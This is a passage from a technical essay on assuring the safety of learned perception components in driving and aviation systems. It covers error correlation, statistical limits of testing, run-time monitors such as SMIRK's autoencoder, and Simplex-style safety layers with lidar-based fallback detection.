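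*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on German traffic signs. The network misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over ten images was still wrong 3.69% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% if the errors had been independent. The researchers added defects such as rain, haze and dirt to the images and kept most of them constant within each series, which makes errors more likely to repeat. Real dirt also stays on a lens for more than a second, so the set-up is fair, but the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

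Voting works best against brief errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a sign-recognition system for small in-car computers, gives the example of a partly hidden sign that the network assigns to one class and then another over several seconds. If the voting window is short, the voted result can switch classes each time the network does.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how perception errors affect driving. They bypassed the sensors of Apollo, an open driving system, and gave it the true positions of other vehicles in a simulator, except during artificial gaps when a vehicle disappeared. They varied the share of time a vehicle was missing and the average length of a gap, and found that the length mattered more.

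None of this gives a general figure for how strongly errors persist, and the answer probably differs between cameras, networks and places. A developer has to measure it. Berk and colleagues give a convenient way to do so:

rate of runs of at least j errors = rate of runs of at least j − 1 errors × probability that such a run continues

Testers can estimate each continuation probability from recorded drives, although long runs are rare and so provide little data. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) recommends a simpler precaution for mobile robots: reporting missed dangers per event as well as per image. It also recommends calculating the uncertainty of error rates from blocks of time, so that nearly identical images do not count as separate observations.

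### A car approaching a stopped vehicle

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, carry out a similar calculation for a car with a laser scanner. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and scans it up to 55 times on the way. A crash requires at least 14 misses. The researchers estimated the miss rate from public driving data and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to allow for the limited number of scans:

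| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate used in the argument | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of 14 or more misses | 1.15×10⁻⁵ | 2.06×10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them. Their calculated risk is high because 67 scans leave so much uncertainty. Collecting more data on crowded scenes might lower that figure with less effort than building a better network.

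The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2×10⁻⁷ per scan. At ten scans a second, even this small probability allows up to one crash in about 125 hours of driving. This upper limit is loose because it assumes a stopped vehicle at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent of one another. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every scan. If one stopped vehicle in 10,000 were of that kind, the calculated chance of a dangerous run of misses would double.

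### How much a test without failures supports

Suppose a tester presents a component with n independent encounters, drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and it never fails. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject a rate of p with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which happens at

n ≈ 3 / p

To show that the component meets Pai's limit of 2×10⁻⁴, the tester therefore needs about 15,000 sign encounters without a miss. At two signs a flight, that is 7,500 flights, which an airline fleet could record. If the component misses one sign, the tester needs about 23,700 encounters to reach the same conclusion, and if it misses two, about 31,500.

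SMIRK braked in all 25 of its pedestrian scenarios. By the same reasoning, this would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 11%, even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real encounters. The developers instead chose them to cover combinations of conditions.

To be likely to pass such a test, a component must be much better than the target. A component that fails at exactly the target rate of 2×10⁻⁴ has a 5% chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a failure. The chance rises to 22% at half that failure rate and 74% at a tenth of it.

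Pai calculates a different sample size, 26,393 independent images, from an inequality that holds for any distribution of the data. With that many images, there should be a 99.9% chance that the measured miss rate per image is within 0.012 of the true rate. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic. The usual approximation for proportions would give about 6,800 images. A test of either size measures only the miss rate per image, and 12 images of the same sign do not count as 12 independent samples.

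The "95%" is how often an inadequate component would fail the test, but many readers take it for the probability that a component which passed is adequate. Berk and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. If only 20% of the sensors that developers test meet the target, and an adequate sensor has an even chance of passing, then nearly 30% of the sensors that pass do not meet the target.

### The limits of road testing

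Under the 3/p rule, strict targets require very long tests. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for systems that may fail only once in ten million to a billion hours. At the stricter end, a test without failures would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a developer would have to run its cars for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

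Testing sensors raises a similar problem. For a limit of one dangerous error in ten million hours, Berk and colleagues calculate that a single sensor needs at least 19.2 million hours of driving without such an error, which they consider infeasible in most practical contexts. The weather during the test also has to match the weather in use. In their example region it snows 5% of the time, so almost a million of those hours have to be in snow.

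Compared with a self-driving car, an emergency brake is easier to test for false braking but harder to test for missed pedestrians. Every harmless kilometre on the road counts as a trial for false braking. Drivers rarely come close to hitting a pedestrian, however, so developers have to stage those encounters with dummies or simulate them.

Each new version of the network needs new evidence. To help provide it, the developer can replay recorded images through the new version instead of driving the distance again. But if the developer keeps adjusting the network until it does well on the same recordings, the results will overstate how well it performs on other images.

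Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of testing needed. Berk and colleagues consider three identical sensors that decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, 40 hours of testing per sensor would be enough to support the limit of one error in ten million hours for the group. But if the sensors each fail at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a correlation of only 0.00001 makes the group's error rate about seven million times higher than it would be if their errors were independent. The developer therefore has to show that the correlation is tiny, which Berk and colleagues expect to require more driving. Butler and Finelli had raised the same objection to redundant software, since testing cannot confirm that failures are independent at such low rates.

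### Whether simulated results hold on the road

A simulator can produce 15,000 encounters overnight, including ones with children and high speeds, without endangering anybody. The results show how the component behaves in the simulator, so the developer needs a separate argument that the simulator is close enough to reality to apply them to the road.

The 3/p rule also limits that argument. Suppose engineers compare 300 real signs with simulated copies, and the network gives the same verdict on every pair. This supports a disagreement rate below 1%, but 1% is 50 times Pai's limit for missed signs. To support a rate below that limit, they would need about 15,000 real signs, as many as for a direct test. A simulator is therefore more convincing for finding failures than for showing that they are very rare, unless there is some independent reason to trust its images.

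Engineers commonly simulate what a car perceives in one of two ways. The first is to imitate the physics of the sensors and run the real network on the resulting images. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that this takes too much computing power to run in real time with the full driving system. Their alternative omits the images and adds statistically realistic errors to the true positions of objects. *PEM* (2023) develops this approach with a separate model of detections and misses for each set of outside conditions, so that misses can persist for a realistic time. The method is fast and well suited to testing the braking logic, but it cannot reveal new weaknesses in the network because its errors are modeled on weaknesses that engineers have already measured.

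Estimating a failure rate in simulation requires knowing how often each situation occurs, even if the simulator is perfect. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a neural network fails to detect a runway during simulated landings. It assumes that approach angles vary around 3 degrees and that the aircraft is more likely to need a detection as it gets closer. The paper suggests learning these frequencies from flight records. If real approaches are steeper or more varied, the failure rate will be different even with the same network and simulated images.

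### Scenario-based testing and what it leaves out

Scenario-based testing divides driving into types of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and tests each type separately. The overall failure rate is then

P(failure) = Σ P(scenario) · P(failure | scenario) + remainder

where the remainder covers everything outside the list. The main benefit is in rare situations. If a type of encounter makes up one in 1,000, a tester who waits for it on the road will need about a million encounters to see it 1,000 times. A tester who stages it 1,000 times without a failure can conclude that it fails in less than 0.3% of cases and adds less than 3×10⁻⁶ to the total.

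This saves fewer tests than it may seem, because common situations still make up nearly all encounters, and the tester still needs around 15,000 of them to support a failure rate of 2×10⁻⁴. The total even rises if the tester calculates a separate limit for each type of situation and adds the limits up. Scenario-based testing saves effort only if there is another reason to believe that failures are concentrated in the difficult types. That is plausible for a braking system, but SMIRK's network mistook pyramids for people in clear daylight, a condition few engineers would have listed as difficult.

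The remainder is harder to deal with, because people can't test a scenario they haven't thought of. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from accident statistics. A US list of typical pre-crash situations covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. They note that this assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. The assumption seems weak for a learned detector. A detector might miss a pedestrian because of an unusual coat, but a human driver is unlikely to, so such crashes may hardly appear in the statistics.

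### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers usually know something about a component before the final test, such as how its developers collected the data or how a similar component performed. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates the prior with the test results.

The choice of prior can change the required hours of driving by more than ten million, even among priors meant for people who know nothing about the error rate. Berk and colleagues use a standard prior of this kind, which leads to the 19.2 million hours above. They also mention another reasonable choice, which gives 30 million hours, the same as the 3/p rule.

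Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a complete prior. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 2×10⁻⁵. The method then considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the least favourable one. If θ is the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and the target is a higher rate p, then after n encounters without a failure

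confidence in the target = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior assumes that a good component is only just as good as stated, and that a bad one only just exceeds the target, which makes it hard to catch. For Pai's limit of 2×10⁻⁴, and a prior belief that the component is at least ten times better than that, the formula gives:

| Confidence before the test | Signs without a miss needed for 95% confidence |
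|---|---|
| 50% | about 16,400 |
| 80% | about 8,700 |
| 90% | about 4,200 |

An assessor who starts at 90% needs less than a third of the original 15,000, while one who starts at 50% needs slightly more than 15,000. The second figure is higher than the original because the method calculates the probability that the component meets the target, which is a stricter standard.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to Kalra and Paddock's questions about self-driving cars. They found that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing, but some targets remain too strict to verify in practice.

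The method still needs independent encounters that represent real use, so it does not solve correlated images or unrealistic simulators. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) derives a probabilistic safety guarantee for mobile robots and treats correlation as the key technical concern, because a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. It sets aside the most extreme cases and adds a safety margin for the rest. That may suit a slow robot, but the extreme cases may matter most for an emergency brake.

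The assessor also has to justify the initial confidence. For a learned component, most of the justification would have to come from the assurance case, including the quality of the data and the independence of the reviewers. Engineers have little experience of how often components with a good assurance case turn out to be ten times better than required, so a figure of 90% would be largely judgement.

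## Monitors that judge whether the learned component can be trusted

Tests before release can show that a pedestrian detector rarely fails, but not that it fails rarely enough to meet a strict target. Some errors will therefore occur on the road, where a run-time monitor may still catch them.

Conventional safety monitors apply a simple rule to a measurement. A mobile robot, for example, can compare its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle and stop if the gap is too small. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is difficult for a car that must recognise pedestrians. A simple laser signal doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from another moving object, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. A camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart,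 but nobody can write a rule about pixel values that determines whether a pedestrian is in the way.

Many monitors check for signs that the network is currently unreliable, without locating the obstacle themselves. They may check the image, the network's internal activity, its output, the operating conditions, or the predicted course of the next few seconds.

### Monitors of the input

The simplest input monitors calculate a few statistics for each input. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly how varied the pixel values are). For each property, the researchers fitted a statistical distribution to the training images and marked off the extreme values.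 The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties is extreme. This check can detect fog or a faulty sensor, but it is unlikely to distinguish an image of a dog from an image of a child, because the two may be equally bright.

An autoencoder is more sensitive to what the image shows. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on the same images as the main network, so it usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor measures the difference as a mean squared error,

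error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values, xᵢ is a value in the original and x′ᵢ is the same value in the rebuilt image. If the error exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the image as out-of-distribution.

### SMIRK's autoencoder

Borg and colleagues use an autoencoder to stop SMIRK from braking for objects that are not pedestrians. They first gave it the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a cube hardly changed the reconstruction error because the background filled most of the picture. They then limited the check to the area around the box that the network draws. They tried three ways to crop the image, and stretching the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

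The autoencoder compresses this small picture into 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size. The monitor rejects the detection if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. At that threshold, it rejects about as many validation images as there are images of outliers in that set.

The monitor is inactive when the object is less than 10 m away, because at that range it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. Once the monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected regardless of later images. Borg and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that the design domain allows only one object at a time.

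The rule removes the protection that a series of images normally gives. Pai's detector can miss a sign in several of its 12 images and still confirm it. SMIRK brakes as soon as one detection passes the checks, but if the monitor rejects the pedestrian before then, SMIRK will not brake for that person until they are within 10 m, if at all.

On the verification data, the monitor had these effects:

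| Quantity | Network alone | With the monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Misses within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test |

The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, which brought false positives below the limit. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians (1.8% of those within 80 m), all less than 50 m away. The network alone would have met even the stricter limit for sequences, so SMIRK exceeds that limit because of the monitor.

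For every false detection it removed, the monitor discarded nine correct ones. That ratio depends on the data, and only 3% of the verification images lack a pedestrian. On a real road, the radar would report far more harmless objects, so the monitor would have more false detections to remove.

The monitor can't recover any of the pedestrians that the network misses, since it examines only the boxes that the network has drawn.

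### Who the monitor rejected

The verification data contain three human figures, and the monitor affected them very differently. These counts cover all distances:

| Figure | Misses, network alone | Misses with the monitor | Added by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |

SMIRK missed the child many times, but almost always at more than 80 m, where it is not required to detect anyone. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the misses that the monitor added, although the network itself recognised him in 99.9% of the images.

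The development data contain two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, but nobody dressed for roadwork. The autoencoder probably reconstructed the roadworker's clothes badly, so the monitor treated a correctly recognised person as an anomaly. His absence from the development data can't be the whole explanation, because the child was also absent and the monitor rejected far fewer detections of the child.

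The component misses the construction worker in roughly 9% of the images within 50 m that show him, compared with an overall miss rate of 3.2% and a limit of 7%. There are about 29,000 such images, since all three pedestrian figures appear in the same scenarios. SMIRK must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and an emergency braking system is especially likely to encounter road workers.

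The weakness matters mainly at lower speeds, or when somebody steps out close to the car. Above 45 km/h, a car reaches the 4 s threshold for a stationary pedestrian while still more than 50 m away, and the monitor discarded no correct detections at that distance. SMIRK braked in all eight system tests with the construction worker (four scenarios, each repeated with slightly changed values), but a system that failed for him 9% of the time would still pass all eight almost half the time.

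The developers saw little sign of this problem in their internal test data, which show two adults in everyday clothes. On those data, the monitor cut false positives within 80 m from 444 to 13 and added only 20 misses. The problem showed up only because Borg and colleagues had kept some pedestrian figures back for verification.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The network classified the construction worker correctly even though the input was unusual, and it can also misclassify an ordinary image. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should catch the network's errors, and that testing how well a monitor recognises unusual images measures something else.

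They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

scope of f = { x : f(x) = the correct answer for x }

A perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects every input that does not come from the training distribution, whereas a perfect safety monitor rejects every input outside the network's scope. That scope is specific to one network, so retraining can change it, even on the same data.

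It is also hard to say where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. None of these steps is an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images.

The researchers tested the difference on networks that classify small pictures of things such as animals, vehicles and house numbers. They assembled 27 sets of unusual images. Some showed new kinds of object, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and others contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to make a network fail. Pairing each set with each of two networks gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

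Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests with new kinds of objects, because the missed errors were on ordinary images. It did worse on altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many altered images that the networks had classified correctly.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful because, even if a network is right about an image unlike anything in its training data, the developer has little evidence that it will be right about the next such image. Dario and colleagues accept some unnecessary rejections as a precaution. That makes sense when the fallback is safe, but when SMIRK's monitor rejects a detection, the car doesn't brake.

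### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error and is useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score monitors by three quantities. In the simplest version, each is a share of all test images:

- safety gain: the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output
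- residual hazard: the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output
- availability cost: the network is right and the monitor rejects its output

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by that error rate gives the share of errors the monitor catches.

This version assumes that a rejection never causes harm. The general version compares the safety of the whole system with and without the monitor, so the gain can be negative. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that must land in an emergency. If the monitor wrongly rejects a good landing site, there may be no other safe one.

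SMIRK has the same problem, because a wrongly rejected detection is a missed pedestrian. The monitor removed 307 errors within 80 m and added 2,762. If a missed pedestrian and a false detection count as equally harmful, its safety gain on the verification data is about −1.6%. An engineer who considers false braking much worse than a missed pedestrian, or who expects many more harmless objects on the road, could calculate a positive gain. The score is useful partly because engineers must state these assumptions to calculate it.

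### Operating conditions and internal activity

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of these scores to compare three monitors on their runway detector. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. To count as correct, a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.7, whereas SMIRK required only 0.5.

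One of the three monitors is the input monitor described above. Another uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check the operating conditions. The aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to the side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify such fixed rules much more easily than a learned detector. The design domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the data set does not record the weather.

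The third checks the network's internal activity using box abstraction. The researchers ran the network on the training images and recorded the values in its last layer before the output, keeping only those from correct detections. They grouped similar sets of values and stored the lowest and highest value in each dimension for each group. These limits define a box around the group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection if its values lie outside all the boxes.

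Guérin and colleagues proposed keeping only correct detections and tried this on a similar monitor. On average, it raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images on which the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
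| Input statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how well each monitor picks out errors. A monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20%. Two of the three monitors barely beat that, while the third, which monitors internal activity, did clearly better.

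Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images the network got right. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

The score is a slightly unfair measure of the monitor of operating conditions, because that monitor is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions for which the developers designed and tested the network, whether or not the network would work elsewhere.

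Engineers can also estimate in advance how much such a monitor will help. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a component meant only for German roads. If half of all out-of-scope uses occur abroad, and a position check detects 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. According to the paper, engineers cannot reasonably justify such a figure for advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of the inputs these detectors are supposed to catch. Engineers can still measure the detectors' false alarms and compare the detectors with each other.

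In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the images with noise, fog, blur and changes in brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of internal activity caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disturbs the internal values it relies on. Under one moderate type of blur, however, the input monitor caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and then checking the network's internal activity on the rest.

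*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check of internal activity. Researchers identify the internal features that a landing network relies on for its output, and the monitor discards any output for which those features are absent. This could catch a normal-looking image that produces a confident but unfounded answer. A box around typical values might miss that case because the box is drawn without regard to what the values represent. However, the new method works only if the researchers have identified the right features.

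### Uncertainty, plausibility and consistency

The easiest output to monitor is the network's confidence score in its answer. Ferreira and colleagues warn that these scores are often too high, because the function that produces them only scales the raw outputs to add up to one and was not designed to give meaningful probabilities.

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles estimate uncertainty better, but they take longer. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of units each time. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. An ensemble works similarly, but compares the answers of several separately trained networks.

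Both methods may take too long for emergency braking. SMIRK took 22 ms to process a typical image and 51.6 ms to process the slowest. At ten images a second, it could process a typical image four times before the next arrived, but the slowest only once. Ferreira and colleagues judge that methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use. They say the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems, though they think this could soon change.

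Plausibility and consistency checks need much less computing. A plausibility check, such as SMIRK's rule that pedestrians cannot fly, tests whether a detection is physically possible. A consistency check compares successive outputs to catch, for example, an object that flickers in and out of view or changes from a car into a pedestrian. Engineers can write these rules by hand or derive them from data, such as the usual size of a bounding box in each part of the image.

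Consistency checks can catch brief errors but not persistent ones, because a network that misses the same person in every image still gives consistent output.

Guerin and colleagues tested such a monitor in a driving simulator. In the scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if the network draws a box in the danger area ahead. The monitor checks the contrast of each image and whether the boxes in successive images are consistent. If it finds an anomaly, the car stops. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain, sun flare and missing pixels.

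When scored image by image, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the network's errors and reduced availability by 6.5%. It did much worse when scored by what happened to the car. About eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those accidents while reducing availability by 80%.

The difference arises partly because an alarm stops the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm eliminates all the remaining driving time. A real car could move off again, so the 80% is too pessimistic. The simulated car also stops instantly, so the experiment overstates the number of prevented accidents. The experiment is small, but it shows that a low rate of false alarms per image can still make a car unusable.

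It also shows how much the consequences of a monitor's mistake depend on the fallback action. The monitor treats a box that suddenly appears in front of the car as a possible false detection, but a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car can produce the same pattern. In this simulation the mistake is harmless because the car stops anyway. If the monitor discarded the detection, as SMIRK's does, the same rule could prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian.

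### Whether newer detectors do better

New detectors keep scoring higher than earlier ones at recognising unusual images, but it is less clear that they catch more of a network's errors.

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on their 54 scenarios. ReAct, a 2021 method that clips unusually high values inside the network before calculating a score, improved error detection. But Outside-the-Box, an older and simpler method that uses boxes around internal values, detected the most errors. This advantage did not show when the researchers scored the monitors on recognising unusual images, so a developer who relies on that kind of ranking can choose the wrong monitor.

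The comparison probably overstates how well most of the monitors would perform in a car. For all except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced errors caught against false alarms. A developer has to set the threshold before knowing which unusual images the car will encounter. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies this choice, and also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones.

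Ferreira and colleagues conclude from their survey that research does not yet show which methods work best. Studies use different tests and reach conflicting results, and several methods that did well in their original papers did badly in a later comparison. Methods based on confidence scores seem to be worse at finding the learned component's errors than at recognising unusual images.

Most detectors were also developed for classifying whole images, and far fewer exist for networks that locate objects within an image, as an emergency brake requires. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues compared in 2026 are deliberately simple, so a more advanced detector might do better. For now, a developer can't choose a monitor from a published ranking and has to test it with the actual network and fallback action. The example of SMIRK's construction worker is a reason to include kinds of people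 missing from the training data in those tests, and to report the results for each group separately.

### Forecasting the course of the situation

Many of a learned component's errors have no consequences. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck will still keep its distance. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) therefore built a monitor that predicts whether the whole system is about to violate a safety requirement.

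One of their examples is an aircraft that steers by camera while taxiing on a runway and must stay within 5 m of the centre line. They measure safety as

y = |distance from the centre line| − 5 m

which is negative as long as the aircraft is safe. At each step, a forecasting network takes the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the learned component, and conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. From these it predicts a range of likely values of y for the next few steps. The monitor uses a value from the pessimistic end of that range and raises an alarm if it reaches zero at any point.

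The researchers generated 1,996 simulated taxi runs, and in about half of them the aircraft strayed too far from the line during the test period. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line parallel to the real one and more than 5 m away. They also tested the method on a lane-keeping car, with much less data. Of the four forecasting networks they compared, the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted violations most accurately. It was most accurate when it forecast only as far ahead as the minimum time needed to react.

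The method does not need access to the learned component's internals, so a carmaker could use it with a network bought from a supplier. But violations are far more common in these simulations than they would be in normal operation, where false alarms could greatly outnumber real ones even at a low false-alarm rate.

The forecast also requires the aircraft's true distance from the centre line, which the researchers propose to measure by satellite positioning. An emergency brake would similarly need the true distance to the pedestrian, measured without relying on the network. A car with a reliable measurement of that distance could also use it to trigger the brakes directly.

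## Independent safety layers that can override the learned component

A second, much simpler program can also use a distance measured without the neural network. The program works out when the car must brake, and overrides the learned component if the car is still heading for the obstacle.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement for control systems under the name Simplex. A high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, runs the system most of the time. A second controller, simple enough to verify, takes over when a monitor detects that the system is close to the edge of its safe region.

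The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. A state is recoverable if the simple controller has a safe action that leads to another recoverable state. The monitor accepts the high-performance controller's action only if the next state is certain to be recoverable, and otherwise uses the simple controller's safe action. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always has a safe action available.

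For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe action is to brake, and the state is recoverable if

d > v·L + v²/(2a)

where d is the distance, v the speed, L the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 70 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 s and braking at 8 m/s², the monitor has to switch at about 26 m. SMIRK can brake from 78 m at the same speed. A Simplex monitor can wait longer because it only has to prevent the collision, and the wait gives harmless objects more time to leave the car's path.

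The monitor also needs trustworthy information. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover whose camera images go only to the high-performance controller. The monitor and the safe controller use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, at about ten scans a second. Their software discards every point above the rover's height of 0.5 m and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. Engineers can check a program that uses these three distances far more easily than one that interprets images.

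Engineers also call such designs run-time assurance, and aviation has a standard for it. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines a run-time monitor with risk mitigation for a network that guides an unmanned aircraft along the runway.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, describes a related design with three parts. A primary system makes a prediction, a guardian checks it, and a fallback system supplies the answer if the guardian rejects the prediction. The result can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, the combination fails at most about three times in a million. This calculation assumes the independence that Berk and colleagues found hard to demonstrate for redundant sensors. Simplex depends less on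 independence because engineers verify the part that takes over.

### Perception Simplex and its speed limit

A safe controller is of little use if it relies on the same detector that missed the obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a safety layer with a second obstacle detector to Apollo, an open driving system. This detector, Depth Clustering, is an algorithm with no learned parts that finds obstacles in lidar data.

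The lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above the other. On a flat road, each beam lands further away than the one below it, and a line through successive points is almost level. Where a beam hits an obstacle, the line turns upwards. The algorithm reports an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

Because this is geometry, engineers can calculate what the algorithm might miss. An obstacle escapes if the beams pass over it, or if a single beam hits it too close to the ground to change the slope enough. The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller. Bansal and colleagues calculated the minimum height at each distance and drew a straight line that never falls below it. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

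y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar, its position on the car and the algorithm's threshold. The researchers extended the analysis to sloping obstacles, gaps under an obstacle, changes in the slope of the road and small measurement errors.

The bound also determines how fast the car may drive. Suppose a regulation requires cars to avoid every obstacle at least H metres high. The algorithm is certain to detect such an obstacle up to a distance of (H − b)/k, or up to the lidar's current range if that is shorter. After subtracting a safety margin, the designer is left with a distance D in which the car must be able to stop. The maximum safe speed is

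v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

which is the switching condition above, solved for speed. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, about the back of a saloon car, Bansal and colleagues arrive at 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That corresponds to a stopping distance of only 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m.

The limit is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Conditions | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|
| As published: braking at 7.5 m/s², delay of 0.01 s | 64 km/h |
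| Delay of 0.3 s | 56 km/h |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 47 km/h |
| Haze that cuts the lidar's range to 10 m | 44 km/h |
| Dense fog that cuts it to 1 m | 13 km/h |
| Lidar with 64 beams instead of 32, obstacle at least 0.5 m high | 120 km/h |

All rows except the first apply the formula to other values. The two shorter ranges follow from typical figures that Bansal and colleagues cite for haze and fog, and the last row uses the lidar in a public data set from the self-driving company Waymo. The published delay seems too short, because the worst computing times that the researchers measured for the safety layer's two parts add up to 0.048 s, and the car also has to wait for the next scan and for the brakes to build up force.

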